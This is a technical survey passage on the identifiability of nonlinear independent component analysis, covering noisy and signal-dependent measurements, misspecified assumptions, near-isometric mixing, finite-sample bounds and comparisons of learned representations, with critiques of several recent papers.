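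We need to know φ_ε to do the division. If we don't, the readings with variance 5 could combine a signal of variance 4 with noise of variance 1, or a signal of variance 3 with noise of variance 2. More generally, a Gaussian part of the signal could equally well belong to the noise.

For linear ICA with additive Gaussian noise, Forré solves this by requiring sources with no Gaussian part, meaning that no source is the sum of a Gaussian variable and an independent remainder. This is stricter than requiring non-Gaussian sources, because the sum of independent Laplacian and Gaussian variables is non-Gaussian but has a Gaussian part. A Laplacian variable alone meets the requirement because its characteristic function, 1/(1 + ω²), shrinks too slowly to contain a Gaussian factor.

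Another approach uses a second reading of the same signal with separate noise. If two sensors record the source at the same strength, and their readings each have variance 5 and a covariance of 4, the signal has variance 4. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) uses such pairs in a nonlinear model with Gaussian noise of unknown variance. Its identifiability proof requires, among other conditions, at least two observed variables per source that depend on that source alone.

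### Structured nonlinear ICA

In a time series, the second reading can come from another moment. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues developed this idea in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*. Their framework also covers spatial data, where the second reading comes from a neighbouring position. The sources are independent of each other, but each depends on its own values at other times or places. The framework needs no auxiliary variable. The mixing function is injective, so there can be more observed variables than sources.

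The noise can have any distribution, even one with infinite variance, and can be correlated between sensors. It must be additive, independent of the signal, and drawn afresh from the same distribution at every time. The proof removes it as follows:

1. For readings at two times, φ_x(ω_1, ω_2) = φ_z(ω_1, ω_2)·φ_ε(ω_1)·φ_ε(ω_2).
2. Dividing by φ_x(ω_1)·φ_x(ω_2), the characteristic functions of the separate readings, cancels the noise. What remains is φ_z(ω_1, ω_2)/[φ_z(ω_1)·φ_z(ω_2)], a property of the signal that we can compute from the data.
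3. If two signals share this ratio, their characteristic functions at a single time differ only by a factor e^(Q(ω)), where Q is a polynomial of degree two or less.
4. The linear part of Q is a constant shift, which the signal can trade with the noise. The quadratic part is a Gaussian component, which a further assumption excludes.

If the signal's values at the two times were independent, the ratio would equal 1 for every signal and carry no information.

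The proof makes three assumptions about f(s). The probability of values beyond a distance r must fall at least as fast as exp(−c·r^q), for some positive c and some q above 3/2. A Gaussian signal meets this condition with q = 2, but a Laplacian one does not, since it has q = 1. The signal at one time must also depend on the signal at another in a non-degenerate way. Finally, f(s) must have no Gaussian part in any direction. Sensors that saturate satisfy this last assumption because their signal is bounded, and an independent Gaussian part would make it unbounded.

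Hälvä and colleagues say that the third assumption cannot hold for Gaussian sources, and that their theorem for such sources therefore covers only noise-free data. The claim about the assumption seems too strong, because a bounded f(s) has no Gaussian part for any distribution of s.

Once the noise is removed, the local condition on time dependence described earlier is enough to separate the sources, but not to determine their order or scales. A source that switches between two hidden states meets this condition if the current state carries information about the next and the densities in the two states are not proportional on any interval, as with two Gaussians of different variances.

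Hälvä and colleagues tested Δ-SNICA, a model in which each source switches between two kinds of linear dynamics, on simulated series of 100,000 steps, with either 3 sources and 12 observed variables or 6 sources and 24. Δ-SNICA recovered the sources better than three alternatives, including an iVAE that received the true hidden states. Another alternative, IIA-HMM, can't reduce the number of variables, so it was run on data that a linear method had already compressed. In a fairer test with three sources and no compression, the average MCC was 0.7 for Δ-SNICA and 0.4 for IIA-HMM.

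These simulations don't test the claim about unknown noise distributions, because the noise was Gaussian and Δ-SNICA assumes Gaussian noise. With linear mixing, they also violate the third assumption, because each source is Gaussian given the sequence of hidden states and so has a Gaussian part.

Hälvä and colleagues also estimated the noise-free observations by passing the posterior means of the sources through the learned mixing function. The other methods that could do this also performed well, even those that separated the sources poorly. But the result depends on the scale used for the sources. For a clip with the posterior N(0, 1) and f(s) = s, the method returns 0. In an equivalent model with t = e^s and mixing function ln t, the posterior mean of t is 1.65, so the method returns ln 1.65 = 0.5. Decoding many samples from the posterior and averaging the outputs gives 0 in both models.

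Δ-SNICA learned five features from 204-channel MEG brain recordings of ten people at rest. A linear classifier then used these features to tell whether a person was hearing a tone or seeing a pattern. It was consistently more accurate with them than with features from two rival methods. Like the earlier MEG tests, this one measures only how useful the features are.

### Noise that depends on the signal

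Many measurement errors grow with the quantity being measured, which violates the assumptions of structured nonlinear ICA. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) notes that most identifiability results assume either no noise or additive, independent noise, and that separating more general noise requires extra assumptions. In *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) allow x = f(s, ε), where the noise ε can depend on the sources s and combine with them in any way. They require three groups of observed variables that are independent of each other given the sources.

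A small example shows why three groups help. A lamp that nobody can see is either dim or bright, and sensors A, B and C each report "low" or "high".

| | Lamp dim | Lamp bright |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A reports "high" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance that C reports "high" | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The noise depends on the signal, since A is wrong 10% of the time for a dim lamp and 20% for a bright one. Let the matrix P hold the joint probabilities of A's and B's reports, and let P_high hold the same probabilities for cases where C also reports "high". Independence given the lamp implies

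P = L·W
P_high = L·D·W

The columns of L are A's report probabilities for each lamp state, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). D is diagonal with entries 0.2 and 0.7, and W holds the joint probabilities of the lamp state and B's report. If B's reports also depend on the lamp, W is invertible and cancels:

P_high·P⁻¹ = L·D·L⁻¹

We can estimate the left side from the reports. Its eigenvalues are C's probabilities, 0.2 and 0.7, and its eigenvectors, each scaled so that its entries sum to one, are the columns of L. From these we can work out how often A and C report "high" in each lamp state, but not which state is the bright one.

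For continuous sources, integral operators replace the matrices, and a 2008 theorem by Hu and Schennach replaces this calculation. It determines the sources up to an invertible function, which can still mix them. Zheng, Liu and colleagues then separate the sources by assuming either sparse mixing or 2n + 1 sufficiently different values of u, both conditions from the noiseless theory. The sources are then determined up to the usual permutation and elementwise transformation.

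Hu and Schennach's original theorem also determines the scale if some known summary of one group's readings equals the source. For example, a thermometer might be right on average at every temperature, however large its individual errors. The recovered temperature is then in the thermometer's units.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested a method based on this assumption, using one source with four noisy measurements. The table gives correlations with the true source. For the recovered source, the value is the median of 25 runs.

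| Noise | Recovered source | First measurement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the source | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Grows with the size of the source | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Independent, about twice as large | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The method removed much of the noise, but the test used only one source, so there was no mixing to undo. In a further test with 2 to 10 sources, the method reached an MCC close to 1, but each observed variable depended on only one source, so that test involved no mixing either.

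The same method produced new estimates of economic growth in developing countries from official figures, satellite images of night-time lights and Google searches. The estimates were within 0.15 percentage points of the official figures for Chile and South Africa. For China and Indonesia, they fluctuated more than the official figures did. The scale of the estimates depends on the official figures being right on average. The method also requires the errors in the three measures to be unrelated. A power cut would violate this requirement, because it would both dim the lights and stop people searching.

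Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, study the effects of such shared errors. Their example is a chest X-ray, where the source is the state of a patient's lung cancer and the noise is how deeply the patient breathed in. Breathing affects many parts of the image at once and may itself depend on the disease, so the parts stay dependent on one another even when we know the disease state.

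In the lamp example, shared errors would move the eigenvalues away from 0.2 and 0.7. If each moves by less than half the gap between them, we can still match it to one lamp state. Li and colleagues' first theorem generalises this, and guarantees recovery up to an invertible function when the violation is small compared with the gaps. Sparse mixing then separates sources that are independent of each other. For larger violations, a second theorem bounds the error in the recovered sources by a multiple of the violation's size.

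The first theorem is hard to apply to continuous sources. The eigenvalues correspond to the probability density of a reading given s, which usually varies smoothly with s, leaving no gaps between them. The error bound doesn't need gaps, but an analyst can't calculate it without knowing how strongly the shared errors violate independence. In simulations, Li and colleagues' method recovered the sources better than methods that assumed conditional independence or noise unrelated to the sources.

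## When the assumptions are wrong

Li and colleagues bound the error between the recovered sources and the closest invertible function of all the true sources. Such a function can mix the sources, so the error could be zero even if every recovered coordinate depended on every true source. They leave a bound on the error for each individual source to future work.

A slightly wrong model can cause two kinds of error. A recovered coordinate may still depend on a single source but on a distorted scale, which often matters little because the general theorems leave the scale open anyway. Or the coordinate may depend on several sources, so it no longer measures any one of them.

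The usual score can hide the difference. Let s_1 and s_2 be independent standard Gaussians, and compare two coordinates:

y = s_1 + 0.1·s_2
y = s_1 + 0.1·(s_1³ − 3·s_1)/√6

One coordinate adds a cubic term to s_1, and the other adds a term that contains s_2. Both terms have standard deviation 0.1 and are uncorrelated with s_1, so each coordinate has a Pearson correlation of 0.995 with s_1. The coordinate with the cubic term is an increasing function of s_1, so its rank correlation with s_1 is exactly 1. The coordinate that contains s_2 has a rank correlation of 0.995.

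### Function classes that can imitate spurious solutions

Some theorems exclude spurious solutions by restricting the mixing function, for instance to polynomials. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, explain why this may give no protection in practice:

1. Let the true mixing function g be a polynomial for which the theorem holds.
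2. Some smooth function f reproduces the data exactly from sources that mix the true ones. The theorem excludes f because it isn't a polynomial.
3. On a bounded region, polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Some polynomial therefore differs from f by at most ε everywhere.
4. If we put the same sources through f and through this polynomial, no observation changes by more than ε.

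The polynomial reproduces the data almost perfectly, but its sources are as badly mixed as those of f. The theorem is a reason to prefer g only if g is exactly a polynomial and we know the distribution of the data exactly. Real-analytic functions on a bounded range have the same weakness, as the poor results for triangular sources suggested earlier.

Preferring simple functions may help, because a polynomial that imitates f will usually need a higher degree than g. But this works only if the true mixing function is simpler than the imitations of every spurious solution, which is hard to verify.

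In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) constructed an example in which preferring the simpler solution leads to the wrong one. They took two standard Gaussian sources and a function that rotates each circle around the origin by its own angle, up to about 105 degrees, and leaves everything beyond radius 1 in place. They trained a piecewise linear neural network to imitate this function and used the network as the true mixing function. In theory, the sources are then identifiable up to a linear transformation.

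Buchholz and Schölkopf started a variational autoencoder at the true solution, but training moved it to a solution that only rotated or reflected the observations. The recovered coordinates therefore still contained the nonlinear mixing near the origin. The example is artificial, but it shows that training can move a model away from the correct solution even when that solution is provably unique.

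This argument does not apply to theorems that allow every smooth mixing function. They rule out f because its sources are dependent for some value of u, so they are most vulnerable to errors in the assumptions about u.

### Mixing that nearly preserves distances

Buchholz and Schölkopf look for a restriction on the mixing function that still helps when it holds only approximately. They choose local isometries, functions that preserve the length of every short step. If the sources move by 0.01 in any direction, the observation also moves by 0.01. Horan and others had proved in 2021 that independent non-Gaussian sources are identifiable when the mixing function is a local isometry. Two local isometries that fit the same data differ by a transformation of the source space that also preserves short distances. This transformation must be linear apart from a shift, so linear ICA leaves only the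 order and signs undetermined.

To measure how far a function is from a local isometry, Buchholz and Schölkopf use the stretching factors σ_1, ..., σ_n of its Jacobian J. The distance from J to the nearest rotation is

dist(J) = √((σ_1 − 1)² + ... + (σ_n − 1)²)

Factors of 1.1 and 1, for example, give 0.1. They combine this with the distance for the inverse Jacobian, over the whole region of source values:

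Θ^p = ∫ [dist(J(s))^p + dist(J(s)⁻¹)^p] ds

where p is a fixed power. When Θ is above zero, spurious solutions exist again, so the method needs a rule for choosing among the models that fit. Buchholz and Schölkopf choose the one whose inverse is closest to a local isometry on average over the data. They prove that its sources equal a rotation of the true ones plus an error at most proportional to Θ. After linear ICA,

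MCC ≥ 1 − C·Θ²

for small enough Θ. Halving Θ thus divides the guaranteed shortfall by four. The theorem requires a bounded source region without gaps, and it gives no value for C. Finding the chosen model is also a difficult optimisation problem, for which they offer no practical algorithm.

The constant in the guarantee can be large. The lamp with brightness b and hue θ, recorded as x_1 = b·cos θ and x_2 = b·sin θ, has stretching factors 1 and b. If b stays between 0.95 and 1.05, the mixing function changes the length of a short step by at most 5%. But if the hue runs from 0 to 1.57, the function bends a narrow strip of source values into a quarter circle, which no linear unmixing can straighten. The guarantee is therefore weak when one source moves the observation much less than another.

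Conversely, Θ can be large when the sources separate perfectly. If a mixing function cubes each source and then preserves distances, the method recovers the cubes, which is only an error of scale. Buchholz and colleagues proved that three or more sources can be separated exactly, apart from some Gaussian exceptions, if the mixing function preserves angles after an arbitrary smooth change of each source's scale. Preserving volume alone is not enough.

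Buchholz and Schölkopf show that a near-isometry arises when each of D observed variables is an independent random smooth function of the n sources. After a common rescaling, the average squared distance from a rotation is then at most (n² + n)/D. For ten sources, this is 0.11 with 1,000 observed variables and 0.0011 with 100,000. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent functions, so these figures are probably too low for images.

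### Almost linear mixtures

For the last step, Buchholz and Schölkopf study a linear mixture with a small nonlinear part:

x = A·s + η·h(s)

They define h to be uncorrelated with the sources, so that A contains the whole linear relationship. Many linear ICA algorithms search for directions in which some statistic of the data, such as the average fourth power, reaches a peak or a trough. For small η, there is still one close to each true direction, at a distance proportional to η. If a recovered source equals the true one plus an uncorrelated error of relative size e, their correlation is

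1/√(1 + e²) ≈ 1 − e²/2

This is why the guaranteed MCC falls only with η². The theorem establishes that a good solution exists, but not that an algorithm will find it from any starting point. The theorem also requires a statistic that responds to the source, as in linear ICA.

Buchholz and Schölkopf mixed five Laplacian sources with a random matrix and added cubic distortions. They used a million samples and started the algorithm at the true unmixing of the linear part so that it would not settle at another local optimum. The errors grew roughly as predicted until η reached about 0.1, by which point they were too large for the approximation to hold. The guarantee therefore covers slight curvature, but little follows from it about strongly nonlinear data.

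Buchholz and Schölkopf assume that the sources are exactly independent and the data unlimited. When there are more observed variables than sources, they also assume that we know exactly which surface the data lie on. This matters because sufficiently wrinkled distance-preserving surfaces can approximate any surface, so the density argument applies again if we know the surface only approximately. They suggest penalising wrinkles, but prove no results for that case.

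*AdaptICA* (2026) tests stronger distortions in simulations with four sources that imitate brain recordings. Its method combines linear ICA with an adjustable power or logarithmic transform from the Box–Cox family. When the true distortions lay outside this family, the method's outputs were less dependent on one another than those of the competing methods, but this did not indicate better separation, because it recovered the mixing matrix only about as well as they did.

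### Sources that remain dependent given u

The earlier example with u = x_1 = s_1 + s_2 showed that an auxiliary variable computed from the observations leaves the sources dependent given u. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that adding noise to u makes the example more realistic without changing the logic. For standard Gaussian sources and noise of variance v, the correlation between the sources given u is −1/(1 + v).

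| Noise variance | Correlation given u | Share of each source's variance that u explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| 9 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

More noise weakens the dependence, but it also weakens the influence of u. No amount of noise solves the problem, because anyone can compute x_1 and add noise to it, and the result contains no information about the sources beyond what x already contains.

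A genuine auxiliary variable can fail if we record it too coarsely. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) describes two sources that both depend on u and are independent only once u is known. Suppose each source equals u plus its own independent noise of variance 1, and we know only which interval u falls in. If u is uniform within that interval, the correlation between the sources is 0.08 for an interval of width 1 and 0.43 for width 3. Long time segments have the same effect when two sources drift together.

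Dependence can also come from one source influencing another. Suppose that loud events tend to produce flashes:

brightness = 0.5·loudness + r

If loudness and r are independent for every value of u, a model with those two as its sources fits perfectly. Its second source is how bright a clip is for its loudness, so it would be wrong to label it "brightness". Adding segments doesn't help if only the distributions of loudness and r change between them. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear influences between Gaussian sources. If each environment changes only a source's own random part, every acyclic pattern of influences fits the data.

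One response is to separate groups of sources rather than individual sources. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) discusses models in which sources may depend on each other within a group, while the groups are independent given the auxiliary variable. The sources within each group may remain mixed.

### Too little variation in u

With too few values of u, some mixtures fit exactly. Suppose that two Gaussian sources have variances 1 and 1 in one segment and 2 and 4 in another. The iVAE theorem needs a third segment. The logarithm of the ratio between the two joint densities is

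s_1²/4 + 3·s_2²/8 + constant

The ratio of the two densities is constant along ellipses, so a map that slides points around the ellipses and preserves one density also preserves the other. Such a map could move (2, 0) to (0, 1.63), on the same ellipse, exchanging a value of one source for a value of the other. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues prove that smooth nonlinear maps of this kind exist whenever both variances rise. If one rises and the other falls, the curves of constant ratio are open and the construction no longer works.

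Weak variation is dangerous in combination with a small violation of independence. Suppose that the mixing is linear and that two Gaussian sources are independent with variance 1 in the first segment. In the second, s_1 has variance v, s_2 still has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.05. A model that assumes independence can fit both segments perfectly by rotating the sources through an angle θ, with

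tan(2θ) = 0.1·√v/(v − 1)

| Variance v | Angle | Recovered coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9° | 1.00·s_1 + 0.03·s_2 |
| 1.5 | 6.9° | 0.99·s_1 + 0.12·s_2 |
| 1.1 | 23° | 0.92·s_1 + 0.39·s_2 |
| 1.01 | 42° | 0.74·s_1 + 0.67·s_2 |

A correlation of 0.05 is harmless in the first row but ruins the separation in the last. The fit is perfect in all four rows, so it can't be used to detect the failure.

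### Classifying well without separating the sources

In the iVAE test described earlier, *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* gave the second source a mean of twice a shuffled segment number. The first source always had mean zero, and only its variance changed between segments. Time-contrastive learning could therefore identify most segments from an exact copy of the second source alone, and it failed to unmix the first.

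The best classifier would still use the first source, but doing so can reduce the loss very little. Suppose there are two equally long segments and the second source's means lie six standard deviations apart. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2). A classifier that uses only the copied variable reduces this to about 0.004, so recovering the first source could lower the loss by at most another 0.004. This gives the network little training signal for undoing a complicated mixing function. The resulting error is one of mixing, because the network's other feature need not isolate the first source.

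### The wrong family of source distributions

If a model assumes the wrong family of source distributions, how wrong the recovered sources are depends on how flexible its mixing function is. A flexible mixing function can sometimes compensate by rescaling each source, so that only the scale is wrong. For example, a Gaussian model recovered the logarithm of a lognormal loudness. A rigid mixing function can't compensate this way, and the model may fit better if its recovered sources are mixtures of the true ones.

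An analyst might apply linear ICA to mixtures of two uniform sources of unit variance but assume that the sources are Laplacian. The Laplacian log-density falls in proportion to |s|, so the model assigns a higher likelihood to coordinates with a smaller average absolute value.

| Coordinates | Average absolute value |
|---|---|
| s_1 and s_2 | 0.87 |
| (s_1 + s_2)/√2 and (s_1 − s_2)/√2 | 0.82 |

Because the assumed family is wrong here, the blends have a higher likelihood than the true sources, and more data only make the fit more likely to select them. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* reports that the lower bound on the likelihood was a good guide to recovery when choosing settings such as the number of layers, but that simulation used data from the assumed kind of model.

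The true distributions may also carry too little information for any model to recover the sources. Suppose two sources are uniform between −1 and 1 in one environment, and in each of two others the range of one source widens to −3 to 3. All three densities are constant inside the original square, so rotating concentric circles within it by different angles has no observable effect, even though the ranges vary considerably between environments. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues use these distributions to show that their theorem for Gaussian sources fails for uniform ones.

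### The wrong number of sources

A model with too few coordinates has to drop some information or merge sources, because no continuous one-to-one function fits two continuous sources into one coordinate. If the model has too many, a spare coordinate may contain only noise, or one source may be split between two coordinates, as happened to GIN with 10,000 data points.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* tested whether the number of sources can be estimated from the data. The simulated data had 80 observed variables and 15 sources, and the model had between 2 and 40 coordinates. The lower bound on the likelihood had a clear bend near 15 coordinates, so an analyst could have guessed the number without knowing the sources. This works best when every source clearly affects the data, because leaving out a source that is barely stronger than the noise hardly changes the likelihood. The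 bend also doesn't show whether the model has separated the sources, since 15 mixed coordinates can describe the same data as 15 separate ones.

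## How much data recovery takes

Even when every assumption holds, a model fitted to a finite sample almost never matches the true distribution exactly. The identifiability theorems do not bound the error in the recovered sources when the match is only close.

Linear ICA needs many samples when the sources are almost Gaussian. In *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014) draw each source value from a Gaussian distribution with probability 1 − β and from some other distribution with probability β. The sources are non-Gaussian for every β above zero, so Comon's theorem applies. But if β shrinks faster than 1/√N as the number of samples N grows, sampling error hides the difference between the true model and a rotated one. The required number of samples therefore grows like 1/β², so reducing β from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by about 100.

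Sokol and colleagues compare cumulative distribution functions, and rare extreme values barely change these functions. If the non-Gaussian values were all 10 or −10, they would stand out and reveal the columns of the mixing matrix even at a smaller β. With milder departures from a Gaussian, such as a uniform distribution, no method can improve on the 1/β² scaling.

Estimates can also be good without exact identifiability. Cui and Xu show that consistent estimation is possible in their models despite the small ambiguity described earlier.

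### A bound for the contrastive method

Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gave the first finite-sample analysis of the method that distinguishes true from shuffled pairs of x and u. They start from the infinite-data proof, which writes the sources as s = v(y) and shows that two quantities are zero for every pair of recovered coordinates y_j and y_k:

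A_i = (∂v_i/∂y_j)·(∂v_i/∂y_k)
B_i = ∂²v_i / ∂y_j ∂y_k

With finite data they are only approximately zero. Lyu and Fu bound the average of B_1² + ... + B_n² in three steps:

1. The average squared error of the classifier's log-odds is at most of order 1/√N + ν, where ν reflects what the network can't represent even with unlimited data.
2. The proof needs second derivatives of the log-odds, and differentiating an approximate function loses accuracy. The bound on the squared error of these derivatives is of order √(1/√N + ν).
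3. The 2n equations of the original proof now have small numbers on one side instead of zeros. Solving them multiplies the bound by 1/σ², where σ is small if u barely changes the source distributions.

The final bound falls as N^(−1/4) until ν dominates. Before then, halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples, and halving the typical size of B_i takes 256 times as many.

Besides the conditions of the original theorem, the analysis assumes independent samples, bounded observations and network weights, and training that finds the best possible network. The learned h must be invertible, and the error in the log-odds must have bounded fourth derivatives. Neighbouring points in a time series usually aren't independent, and the ReLU networks in Lyu and Fu's experiments violate the derivative condition because they have kinks. The bound also contains a factor of roughly e^(α/2), where α is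 the largest log-odds the network can produce. This factor is about 22,000 for α = 20, so an analyst can't use the bound to decide how many samples to collect.

Lyu and Fu also make a mistake in choosing their error measure. They state that the sources are separated if every B_i is zero, but v_1 = (y_1 + y_2)/√2 has no mixed second derivative and still blends two coordinates. A_i detects this blend, with a value of 1/2. The proof looks repairable, because the A_i are unknowns in the same equations and the third step bounds them too. Even then, the measure depends on the scale of the coordinates. Doubling every coordinate divides A_i and B_i by four without improving the separation, so a small value means little unless the scale is fixed, for instance by requiring unit variances.

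The experiments used two sources, five time segments and either 5,000 or 10,000 samples. Lyu and Fu scored recovery by mutual information, which suits the theorem because elementwise distortions don't affect it. The score improved as the network's hidden layers widened from 4 to 64 units, then declined. In a second simulation, where u was another view of the same sources, the decline began at 128 units with 5,000 samples and at 256 with 10,000. This agrees with the predicted trade-off, in which a wider network can represent more functions but needs more data. Two sample sizes are too few to test the rate.

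### A proposed formula for the sample size

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims a much simpler requirement for the contrastive approach:

N ∝ (d + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²·Δ)

Here d is the number of sources, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and ε is 1 minus the MCC. Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source distributions at two values of the auxiliary variable u, so it is large when u strongly affects the sources. The table gives the right-hand side for δ = 0.05. The actual sample size would be the value in the table times an unknown constant.

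| Sources d | Error ε | Strength Δ | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 5,200 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 650 |

In Jiang's simulations, reaching an error of 0.10 took exactly 500 samples per source for 10 to 50 sources, and the required sample size was almost perfectly proportional to 1/Δ. But when Jiang fixed the number of sources at ten and increased the sample size from 500 to 10,000, the error barely changed. Under the formula, the error should fall as N^(−0.5), or by 78% over this range. In the best of 15 training configurations, the exponent was −0.0014, a reduction of 0.4%, and in many others the error rose.

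Jiang attributes this to imperfect training. Networks that started near the true solution did improve with more data, which supports this explanation, but their error fell only from 0.58 to 0.51, while the formula predicts a fall to 0.13.

These results also undermine the good fits, because if the error barely depends on the sample size, there is no definite sample size at which it reaches 0.10. The simulation results also conflict. For ten sources and Δ = 1, the reported error is 0.10 with 5,000 samples in one simulation, but between 0.53 and 0.65 in another with the same settings.

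The MCC here uses Pearson correlation, so ε can approach zero only if each source is recovered up to a multiplier and a shift, but the contrastive theorem guarantees recovery only up to an elementwise invertible transformation. If a source s is standard Gaussian and the method returns e^s, this fully satisfies the theorem's guarantee, but the correlation is 0.76. No amount of data would then bring the error for that source below 0.24.

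None of Jiang's listed assumptions closes this gap. They concern the smoothness of the mixing function, the complexity of the network, the behaviour of the loss and a positive Δ. In the proof, Jiang assumes that the best solution is a rescaled permutation of the sources and cites the 2019 theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues, which doesn't establish that. The gap could be closed by a known source family, such as Gaussian sources whose means and variances both change, or by source distributions that are fixed in advance, if they varied enough. Jiang's loss function contains the source densities, but the assumptions don't require the analyst to know them.

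A positive Δ doesn't guarantee separation. In the earlier case of Gaussian sources whose means alone change, Δ is 50 if the variances are 1 and one mean moves by 10. The formula would then give a very small sample size, but no number of samples is enough to separate these sources.

Jiang's derivation of the claimed rate also drops a term proportional to √(d/N) when solving for the error. Keeping the term gives N ∝ 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples instead of four. Jiang claims a matching lower bound, but its proof uses models that differ in the signs of their sources, which the MCC ignores. The formula is therefore best treated as a conjecture.

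### Do close distributions imply close sources?

More data can bring a model's distribution closer to the true one. Whether the recovered sources also get closer to the true sources depends on the class of models and on how we measure the distance between distributions.

In a suitably bounded class, as the distributions of two models become ever more similar, their sources must eventually become similar too. Suppose the sources stayed apart. If the class contains the limits of its own sequences, there would be two limiting models with equal distributions and different sources, which contradicts identifiability. This argument does not apply to polynomials of unlimited degree, because their limits need not be polynomials, and so they can approximate spurious solutions.

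Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, proves a result of this kind for mixing functions made of finitely many linear pieces, each with its own shift, and sources that follow a mixture of Gaussians. If the conditions for identifiability hold with some margin, close observed distributions imply close mixing functions and close source distributions, apart from one rotation or reflection. The theorem gives no rate, but in a numerical example Wu varied one such margin, the source distribution's distance from having a symmetry. As this margin fell from 0.64 to 0.02, the sample size needed to reject a wrong mixing function grew from 29 to 29,211.

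The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum likelihood reduces, can be a poor guide to the sources. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that predict a label y from an input x by

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

where f(x) is a list of learned features and g(y) is a vector for each label. Many classifiers and language models have this form. So does the segment classifier in time-contrastive learning, if one feature is constant. When two such models give identical probabilities, their features agree up to an invertible linear transformation, provided that the features and label vectors vary in every direction.

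Two models can assign nearly identical probabilities without their features agreeing even approximately. Nielsen and colleagues place the features in clusters, one per label, and build a second model by rearranging the clusters together with their label vectors. As the label vectors get longer, the features stay the same, but both models become nearly certain of the same label for every input, so the divergence between them approaches zero. The table shows the mean canonical correlation between the two models' features, which is 1 when one set is a linear transformation of the other.

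| Length of label vectors | Divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence gives little weight to improbable labels. Suppose one model gives three labels the probabilities 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The divergence is only 0.005, but the second label is 19 times as probable as the third in one model and 19 times less probable in the other. The features also have to account for such ratios.

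Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance based on the variance of differences in log-probability. Under further conditions that ensure the labels and inputs vary enough, a distance of ε limits the dissimilarity of the features to 2Mε, where M is the number of features. Dissimilarity is at most 1 on their scale, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). The image classifiers they trained were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

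A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y), centred so that they average zero over the labels. If the mean squared distance between two models' logits is small compared with how much the logits vary in every feature direction, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1. The divergence controls this distance only if every probability stays above some floor τ:

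squared logit distance ≤ (4·(ln τ)²/τ) · divergence

For τ = 0.001, the factor is about 191,000, so even a divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only a squared distance below about 19, a bound too weak to be useful.

The follow-up tested this by training student models to imitate a teacher. On an artificial dataset with seven labels, all students were 99.9% accurate, but those trained on the divergence had a mean canonical correlation of 0.58 with the teacher, compared with 0.999 for those trained on the logits. Equally accurate models can therefore have very different features. The logit-trained students also had the lower divergence, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of closeness in each distance.

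For time-contrastive learning, the risk is greatest when segments are easy to tell apart, because many segment probabilities are then close to zero. Heavily overlapping segments avoid this problem. But similarity up to a linear transformation still leaves the sources mixed, so these bounds cover only the step before the sources are separated.

### What agreement between training runs can show

Analysts of real data can't compare recovered coordinates with the true sources, so they often compare training runs instead. Disagreement between runs limits how well both can match the sources. If two runs give coordinates with a rank correlation of 0.9, they can't both have a rank correlation above 0.975 with the same source. If the correlation is treated as the cosine of an angle, the two coordinates are about 26 degrees apart, so at least one must be about 13 degrees or more from the source.

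Models that perform similarly can learn different features. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two features on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their features was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. The divergence between these models was about 1.1, so their distributions were not nearly equal despite their similar losses. In a separate artificial task, wider networks agreed more closely in both their distributions and their features.

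Agreement between runs shows that a result is reproducible under the conditions they share, as with the geodesic distances compared across retrained models, but the result can still be wrong. The Darmois construction has no random starting point, so repeating it on the same film clips always gives the same coordinates. In the earlier example, one of those coordinates was brightness as a share of loudness plus brightness, which is neither source.

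Neural networks can share an error for less obvious reasons. In Buchholz and Schölkopf's experiment, described earlier, training moved a variational autoencoder away from the true solution towards a simpler one. If other runs have the same bias towards simple functions, they could all recover the same wrong sources. The greater agreement between wide networks might also reflect a shared bias, and that task had no true features to check it against.

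Runs on the same data also share its sampling error. Training on separate halves of the data exposes some of this error, but not errors caused by assumptions and preferences that the runs share. To estimate the error in the recovered sources, an analyst can generate artificial data of the same size from the fitted model, refit the model to them from new starting points, and compare the results with the known artificial sources. Poor recovery would be a warning about the original analysis, though good recovery would show only that the method works on data that satisfy the model.
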